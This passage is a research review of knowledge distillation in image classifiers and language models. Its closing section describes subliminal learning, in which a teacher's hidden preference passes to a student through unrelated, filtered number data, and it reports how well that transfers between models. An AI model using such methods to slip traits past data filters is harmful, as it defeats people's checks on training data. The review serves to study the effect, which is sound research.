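Zhang and Sabuncu also ran ten generations of self-distillation with a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. Test accuracy generally rose, as did the average entropy of the teachers' labels and the variation between images in the probability of the correct class. Raising the temperature of a single teacher's labels, without softening the student's output, worked better than all ten generations. Above a temperature of about 2.5, entropy kept rising, but the variation between images and the students' accuracy levelled off. This suggests that variation matters more than entropy, although changing the temperature also alters other properties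 of the labels.

### Do different seeds learn different features?

*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) identifies the unused information most directly. People can recognise a car by its headlights or its wheels. Suppose that each class has two such features and that a fraction μ of images clearly show only one of them. A network learns whichever feature its random starting weights favour. With that feature, it can classify every image that shows both features and half of the images that show only one. It memorises the remaining training images without learning the other feature, so its training accuracy is 100% but its error rate on new images is μ/2.

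A student with a different seed has an even chance of favouring the other feature. If it does, the teacher's labels can teach it the feature that the teacher has learned. For example, a cat's eyes in a photograph may look a little like headlights. A teacher that recognises headlights gives "car" a slightly higher probability for this photograph, and a student that recognises only wheels can't match this dark knowledge until it learns about headlights too.

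On average, the two networks together miss a quarter of the features, so the error rate falls to about μ/4. If 20% of images show only one feature, the error rate falls from 10% to 5%. For a two-layer network and artificial data of this kind, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the error falls from at least 0.49μ to at most 0.26μ. Different random seeds lead the networks to learn different parts of the information already in the images, although the seeds themselves contain no information about cars.

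In tests of six ResNets on CIFAR-100, self-distillation raised accuracy by 1.5 to 2.2 points, with an average of 1.9. Distilling an ensemble of ten networks into one raised it by 2.4 points. In the theory, a network distilled from an ensemble learns nearly all the features, so self-distillation should achieve about half of that gain. It achieved about four fifths, so the theory correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its relative size.

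The theory also predicts that self-distillation won't help a model whose features are fixed in advance. Allen-Zhu and Li tested nine such models on CIFAR-10, and self-distillation improved only three, although they compared each student with the best of ten ordinary models, which made improvement harder to show. The fixed-feature models resemble those in Mobahi and colleagues' theory, so stronger regularisation alone probably doesn't explain the more consistent gains in ordinary networks.

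Pham and colleagues argue that if each student adds features of its own, further rounds should keep improving accuracy. They ran three rounds on CIFAR-10 with two architectures and several settings. On average, students beat the original teachers by 0.16 points after one round, and by 0.08 points after two rounds and after three. This counts against a simple version of the theory, but Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem covers only one round, and real students may not pick up every feature their teachers have. Pham and colleagues also found that students improved as the teacher ensemble grew from two networks to nine, which fits the theory well.

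Their explanation is that self-distillation finds flatter minima, meaning solutions where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly, but flatness doesn't reliably predict the accuracy gains. Students on CIFAR-10 were flatter than their teachers after one round. On photographs of house numbers, however, the first student was more accurate than its teacher but less flat by both of their measures, and the second student was much flatter than the first but less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a training method designed to find flat minima also beat most of the self-distilled networks, although its solutions were less flat.

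### Does distillation only make training faster?

*Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation* (Xie, Schmidt and Duchi, 2026) proposes that distillation makes training easier without improving the best solution a student can reach. In one of the paper's models, the teacher receives every feature of the input and the student receives only some. The student reaches the same solution whether it trains on hard labels or on the teacher's predictions.

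In linear regression, a student trained on a teacher's predictions reaches the same solution as one trained on the original labels. Fitting a model projects the labels onto the set of predictions that the model can make. Because the teacher's set contains the student's, projecting onto the teacher's set and then onto the student's gives the same result as projecting directly onto the student's. However, the teacher's labels remove random variation from the gradient, so training settles faster. In tests on clothing images, students with 100, 300 or 500 features all approached the final solution in fewer steps with a teacher.

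In self-distillation, the teacher and student can make the same set of predictions, so this model implies that the student ends up identical to its teacher. It therefore can't explain why born-again networks do better than their teachers. Real networks have many solutions that fit the training data, and easier training might lead to a better one, but this model has only one solution, so it can't represent that effect.

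A student that copied its teacher on every image would have the same accuracy, so any gain has to come from the images on which they differ. In 2021, Stanton and colleagues studied how closely students match their teachers, which they call fidelity, and found that students could improve without matching closely. Pham and colleagues found that the logits of successive models on test images became more alike with each round of self-distillation, which may be why later rounds improved accuracy so little.

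### Can information theory account for limited learners?

Shannon's mutual information does not depend on how hard the information is to extract. Suppose X consists of two random bits and Y is 1 if they differ. X contains one bit of information about Y, but a linear classifier can get at most three of the four combinations right. If a program first compares the two bits and gives the classifier the result, the classifier can get all four right. The comparison adds no information about Y, but it puts the information already in X into a form that a linear classifier can use.

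Xu and colleagues proposed a measure of this in 2020. For a family V of predictors, the usable information is

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Here H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise about Y that any predictor in V can achieve given X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without X. If V contains every possible predictor, the usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, processing X can increase the usable information, as in the example with two bits, so the data processing inequality no longer holds.

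This removes the apparent conflict with the inequality but doesn't explain self-distillation. The usable information in a photograph depends on the best predictor in the family V, so it is the same for the teacher and student, which both belong to V. Self-distillation instead changes which predictor training finds.

A suitable measure would also have to depend on the training procedure and the amount of data. The code that Yang, Shi and colleagues used to measure complexity depends on both, because the sender and receiver retrain the same network before each block of labels. They could instead train a teacher and then a student. The receiver can compute the teacher's labels from what has already arrived, so those labels add no bits to the message. If the student predicts the next block better than its teacher would, the message gets shorter. In Zhang and Sabuncu's experiment, the cross-entropy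 on test images fell over the generations, so a self-distilled network would probably shorten this code, even though the teacher's labels add no information to the training set.

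## Do the explanations hold for language models?

For a language model, the classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, and the hard label is the token that actually came next. The same formulas apply, but with far more classes. GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025).

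Hard labels are also much noisier for text than for images. A photograph of a car usually has one right answer, but "Yesterday I bought a" can continue in thousands of ways. The true soft label spreads its probability over all of them, while the training text contains only one sample. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model on web text and measured an average loss of 2.75 nats per token on new text (*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*). That is about 4 bits, the uncertainty of an even choice among 16 tokens. Some of this loss comes from what the model hasn't learned, but much of it probably comes from real ambiguity in the text. If teachers help by estimating the true class probabilities, as Menon and colleagues argue, they should help more with text than with handwritten digits, whose labels are almost certain.

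### What does each kind of distillation pass on?

| Method | Who writes the text | What the student receives at each token |
|---|---|---|
| Full matching | Usually people | The teacher's probability for every token |
| Top-k matching | Usually people | The k largest probabilities |
| Training on sampled text | The teacher | One token chosen by the teacher |
| On-policy distillation | The student | The teacher's probability for the student's token, or its full list |

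Top-k matching saves computation and storage, but its effect depends on how it handles the remaining probability. Suppose k is 2, and the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and spreads the other 0.2 over thousands of tokens. One version rescales the top two probabilities to 0.625 and 0.375, rescales the student's probabilities for the same two tokens, and compares the results, so the student gets no signal about how much probability the other tokens should get. Another version adds a single "everything else" class with probability 0.2.

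A third version keeps the loss terms for the two tokens unchanged and drops the rest. Its loss is lowest when the student gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375 and every other token zero, so it makes the student overconfident. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used this version. With k = 1, every student became so bad at predicting ordinary text that the paper leaves those runs out.

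A student trained on text sampled from the teacher is again learning from hard labels. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that over many samples these labels average to the teacher's full distribution, so the objective is the same as training on that distribution directly. This holds only if the teacher's tokens are sampled from its distribution. If the teacher always picks its most probable token, the text never includes the alternatives.

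An experiment in the same report suggests that training on single draws can make a model worse. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open language model, on answers that the same model had generated. The model already matched the distribution behind its labels, so full soft labels would have left it unchanged. With single draws, it got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. Thinking Machines attributes this to random differences in each batch, which push the model away from its starting point, after which the samples no longer match it.

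The first three methods share a weakness, which *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls exposure bias. The student trains on text that someone else wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. One early mistake can take it into contexts it never saw in training. On-policy distillation avoids this:

1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads it and computes t(y), the probability it would have given each token y at that point.
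3. Each token gets the reward log t(y) − log q(y), where q(y) is the student's own probability.
4. The student adjusts its weights to make tokens with high rewards more likely.

The reward averages −D(q‖t) over the student's draws, so the method minimises the divergence from the student to the teacher.

The teacher's scores measure how likely the teacher would have been to write each of the student's tokens, not whether the answer is right. In one example from the report, the student was asked how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan, treated the question as arithmetic and got it wrong. The scores penalised the tokens that began the misleading steps but not the wrong answer itself, because that answer was entirely predictable from the text before it.

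### Does feedback on every token explain the savings?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and learns only whether it succeeded. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) argues that this provides a fixed number of bits per attempt, while supervised learning provides a number that grows with the length of the text. In one of its experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems, which at one bit per attempt supplied at most about 320,000 bits. The company used the argument to predict that reinforcement learning needs to train very few parameters. As predicted, training about 3 million added parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion.

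According to Ord, the next token can provide at most about 16 bits of information, and about 3 once the model predicts text well, whereas a 10,000-token attempt that ends in success or failure provides at most 1 bit. It provides the full bit only when the success rate is 50%, and 0.08 bits when the rate is 99%.

On-policy distillation combines the student's own attempts with a score for every token, and its measured savings are large. Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths by reinforcement learning, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached its teacher's level in under 10 training steps, where reinforcement learning had taken 70. Total computation fell by a factor of 50 to 100, partly because distillation also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches. The report cites a similar result from Qwen3's developers:

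| Training after imitation of a teacher | Competition maths (AIME 2024) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation also seemed to take 9 to 30 times less compute than training on more of a teacher's text, but that figure relies on an extrapolation. The company had trained on 400,000 examples and estimated that matching on-policy distillation's score would take 2 million.

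The 10 distillation steps don't include the 70 steps that produced the teacher, so distillation saves training only when a teacher already exists. Thinking Machines describes reinforcement learning as mostly a search for good strategies, and distillation as a shortcut once someone has found one.

This teacher started from the same weights as its student, and everything else it knew came from the training questions and the rewards, at no more than one bit per attempt. By the data processing inequality, the student can't learn more about the right answers to maths questions from the teacher's scores than from those sources, however dense the scores are. The scores put the same knowledge into a form that gradient descent can use much faster. In a further test, the student approximately matched its teacher after training on 5,120 attempts at a single question. The student gained this knowledge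 from the teacher's judgement of each step rather than from the question's answer.

Counting bits also doesn't measure how relevant they are to the task. Ord calls his figures ceilings and notes that much of the text on the internet has little value to users. A blog essay, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), argues that most tokens in a long solution have little effect on whether it succeeds, so their gradients are mostly noise, while the reward depends only on success. As evidence, it says that fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers works less well than reinforcement learning, even though fine-tuning gives feedback on every token. The essay describes itself as speculative and reports no measurements, but its objection is a good one. It also says that a few relevant bits can only adjust a model that is already strong.

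### How does the divergence control the student's uncertainty?

Ordinary distillation minimises D(t‖q), the forward divergence from teacher to student. On-policy distillation usually minimises the reverse divergence, D(q‖t). *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) proves that a student trained with the forward divergence ends up more uncertain than its teacher, and gives the exact difference.

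The proof considers one small change to the student, which is to multiply all its logits by 1 + ε. A language model can make this change by scaling the weights of its last layer. In a given context, the cross-entropy with the teacher becomes, in natural-log units,

−(1 + ε) Σₖ tₖzₖ + ln Σₖ exp((1 + ε)zₖ)

The derivative at ε = 0 is

Σₖ qₖzₖ − Σₖ tₖzₖ

At the end of training no small change lowers the loss, so this derivative must average zero over all contexts. Since ln qₖ equals zₖ minus a constant that is the same for every token, the averages of Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ and Σₖ tₖ ln qₖ must also be equal. Reversing the signs gives

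average H(q) = average H(t,q) = average H(t) + average D(t‖q)

The student's entropy therefore equals its cross-entropy with the teacher. It exceeds the teacher's entropy by whatever mismatch training could not remove.

For example, suppose the next word in a weather forecast can be "wind", "sun" or "snow". The teacher assigns these words probabilities of (0.5, 0.49, 0.01) when the forecast is in a story set in summer and (0.5, 0.01, 0.49) when the story is set in winter. The student can't distinguish the two stories, so it has to assign the same probabilities in both.

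| | Wind | Sun | Snow | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, summer | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 1.07 |
| Teacher, winter | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 1.07 |
| Student, forward divergence | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| Student, reverse divergence | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.98 |

The forward student averages the two distributions. Its divergence from the teacher is 0.43 bits, which is exactly the rise in entropy. The reverse student gives little probability to tokens that have almost no probability under the teacher in at least one of the two stories, and it is more confident than the teacher. The reverse divergence has no such exact relation to entropy. In simulations by Zucchet and Linderman, minimizing it usually lowered entropy, but raised entropy when the student had too many contexts to fit or the teacher was very uncertain. If the student can match its teacher closely, the choice of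 divergence makes little difference.

Training on ordinary text is a special case of forward distillation, in which the "teacher" is the unknown distribution that produced the text. The relation then predicts that a model's entropy equals its training loss. Zucchet and Linderman checked this on OLMo 2, a family of open models, and found that the two matched closely at every model size. The match held on whichever data the model had trained on last, so after fine-tuning it no longer held on the original training text.

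They then tested the choice of divergence separately from the source of the text. A student with 0.6 billion parameters learned maths from three larger teachers. The forward divergence raised the student's entropy and the reverse divergence lowered it, for every teacher and both sources of text. Using text written by the student raised entropy slightly, with an effect a third to a half as large as that of the divergence. Each curve comes from a single run, but the pattern was the same throughout. The low entropy associated with on-policy distillation therefore comes mainly from the reverse divergence.

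Entropy matters most when a model teaches itself. In a chemistry experiment, the teacher was the same model as the student, but it also received feedback about how to solve the task, which made the teacher more confident. With the reverse divergence, each drop in the student's entropy carried over to the next teacher until entropy collapsed. Among settings that avoided a collapse, accuracy differed by only a few percentage points, so entropy was a poor guide to accuracy.

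The relation also fits Sultan's finding that distillation can make a student more confident. The relation implies that the student's entropy is higher than its teacher's, but it can still be lower than that of a student trained on hard labels.

### Why do distilled models memorise less?

Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on a million passages of web text. They then trained two copies of a smaller model on the same passages, one on the actual next tokens and one on the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 2. They counted a passage as memorised if the model reproduced its second 50 tokens exactly when given the first 50. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better.

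| Model family | Memorised: teacher | Memorised: hard labels | Memorised: student | Perplexity: teacher | Perplexity: hard labels | Perplexity: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.07% | 15.7 | 17.7 | 17.3 |
| OLMo-2 | 8.90% | 0.40% | 0.09% | 26.3 | 34.6 | 28.2 |
| Qwen-3 | 3.45% | 0.86% | 0.26% | 23.5 | 33.2 | 25.7 |

The students predicted new text better and memorised less than half as much. Among the Pythia models, about 96% of what the student memorised was text that both the teacher and the hard-label model had memorised too. These passages were easy to compress, which suggests they were repetitive or formulaic.

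Borkar and colleagues looked for the cause in 696 passages that the teacher and the hard-label model had memorised but the student had not. For each model, they compared the probability it gave to the actual text with its average entropy. The teacher gave the text a high probability and had low entropy. The hard-label model also gave it a high probability, but with much higher entropy. The student gave it a low probability and had high entropy. They conclude that hard labels force a small model to memorise passages on which its predictions are uncertain, while soft labels let those predictions stay uncertain.

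This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The teacher was confident on these passages, so its labels there would be close to hard ones at a temperature of 1. Much of the softness must come from the temperature, which has a large effect when there are so many classes. If a teacher gives the right token 99% and spreads the other 1% evenly over 50,000 tokens, a temperature of 2 lowers the right token's share to about 4%. Real teachers spread the remainder less evenly, so the effect is weaker, but raising the temperature did reduce memorisation further.

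Soft labels weren't necessary for the reduction either. A student trained on text that the Pythia teacher had written also memorised 0.07%. It saw the original continuation only where the teacher reproduced it, so it had much less to memorise. However, it inherited 50 of the passages that only the teacher had memorised, compared with 18 for the student trained on soft labels. In classifiers trained on random labels, soft labels leaked more than hard ones, so which kind leaks more depends on the task.

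### When does distillation beat ordinary training?

*Distillation Scaling Laws*, by Busbridge and colleagues, gives the most systematic answer for training from scratch. It covers models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of text. The usual formula for the loss of a model with N parameters after D tokens is

L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^c

where A, B, a, b and c are fitted constants. E is the loss that no model can avoid, and corresponds to the entropy of the text itself. The second term corresponds to the divergence from the true distribution to the model's. The paper fits a similar law for students, with the teacher's loss as an additional input.

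Distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if the student's training data or computation stays below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and the teacher already exists or has other uses. With enough data or computation, ordinary training does at least as well. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) finds the same trend in models trained to follow instructions. Distillation's advantage over fine-tuning shrank as the data grew, although a stronger teacher restored it.

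Menon and colleagues' theory predicts this pattern, because more data averages out the noise in hard labels but not a teacher's errors. The best settings also fit the theory. A temperature of 1 gave the best students, and leaving out the hard labels worked about as well as the best mixture. Language-model teachers may also estimate the true probabilities better than image classifiers. Most of the teachers in these experiments saw each passage only once, so they had little chance to memorise it, and the students trained on different text.

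The information-theoretic explanation doesn't account for the capacity gap, in which a stronger teacher can produce a worse student, and which also appeared in these experiments. A teacher with a lower loss is closer to the true distribution, so by this explanation it should produce a better student. The divergence between student and teacher grew as teachers improved, which suggests that small students could not imitate the best teachers.

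Some students reached a lower loss than their teachers. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) also finds that self-distillation can improve on well-regularised ordinary training when text is scarce. So the puzzle of why self-distillation helps applies to language models too.

### Can labels carry information unrelated to the task?

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up its teacher's preferences from data that have nothing to do with them, an effect they call subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure:

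1. Give a teacher some trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
2. Collect its answers to unrelated requests, such as requests to continue a list of numbers.
3. Fine-tune a student on those answers.
4. Ask the student about the trait.

The student often shares the teacher's preference, even after a filter has removed every explicit reference to the animal.

Cloud and colleagues' theory assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights, and a simplified version shows why this helps. If the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change Δ, its outputs change by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student minimises the squared difference from those outputs, its first training step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with Δ is proportional to ‖JΔ‖², which is never negative.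 The student therefore moves towards the teacher's weights or at right angles to that direction, whatever the training text is about.

Tang, Anand and Paulo replicated the effect and found that the teacher and student don't need the same starting weights. In contrast, Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared start is necessary. Tang and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers that preferred a certain animal, and counted how often a student's probability for that animal exceeded the highest value among comparison students. The table shows their results for Pythia models with 160 million parameters.

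| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison student | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the weakest transfer occurred far more often than expected by chance. But transfer was much stronger when the teacher and student started from the same model, and many of the strongest results between different models came after long training that also damaged the student's general ability. With full soft labels and on-policy training, preferences transferred between different models about as well as between identical ones.

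Soft labels make the effect easier to explain. Even if the training text never mentions a bear, the label at every position includes the teacher's probability for "bear". Hinton and colleagues' student model learned in the same way about the digit 3, which was missing from its training data. Transfer fell sharply when Tang, Anand and Paulo removed 43 animal names from the loss. Some transfer remained between identical models, although related words may account for part of it.

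With sampled numbers, the signal must lie in the numbers. Schrodi and colleagues traced it to a few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that five tokens per answer account for about 70% of the difference in probability caused by the trait. The signal isn't always specific to one trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes develop a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's.

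Tang, Anand and Paulo counted how often a biased teacher began its answers with each number, then replaced every number in an unbiased model's answers with a random draw from those frequencies. The new numbers were independent of the request and of each other, so as labels they had zero mutual information with their context. Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the teacher's preference. OLMo students acquired 5% to 36%, and in earlier experiments on larger models, shuffling the numbers had removed most of the effect. Where the effect survives, the labels carry information about the teacher but none about the input. Measures such as I(X;Ŷ|Y), which compare a teacher's outputs across inputs, cannot detect this information.

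### Which explanations have researchers tested on text?

The review by Fang and colleagues presents language-model distillation as an extension of the statistical principles behind classical distillation. The formulas carry over, but the evidence is uneven.

The idea that a teacher supplies better probability estimates has the most support, mainly from the scaling experiments and the damage done by single draws. But none of those experiments directly measured how far a teacher's probabilities were from the true ones. The experiment that removed animal names gives some support to the idea that unlikely classes matter, though it measured an unwanted preference rather than accuracy. The memorisation results suggest that distillation regularises language models, but they don't separate the effect of the labels' softness from the effect of their content.

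None of these studies tested the information bottleneck, the idea that models trained from different random seeds learn different features, or the role of conditional mutual information. Conditional mutual information, which measures how much a teacher's outputs vary among inputs with the same label, may also be hard to interpret for text. The outputs vary little for photographs labelled "car", because the photographs have much in common, but passages that continue with "the" have almost nothing in common, and any competent model's predictions for them differ widely. The measure would then be large for every good teacher and would mostly reflect the ambiguity of language.
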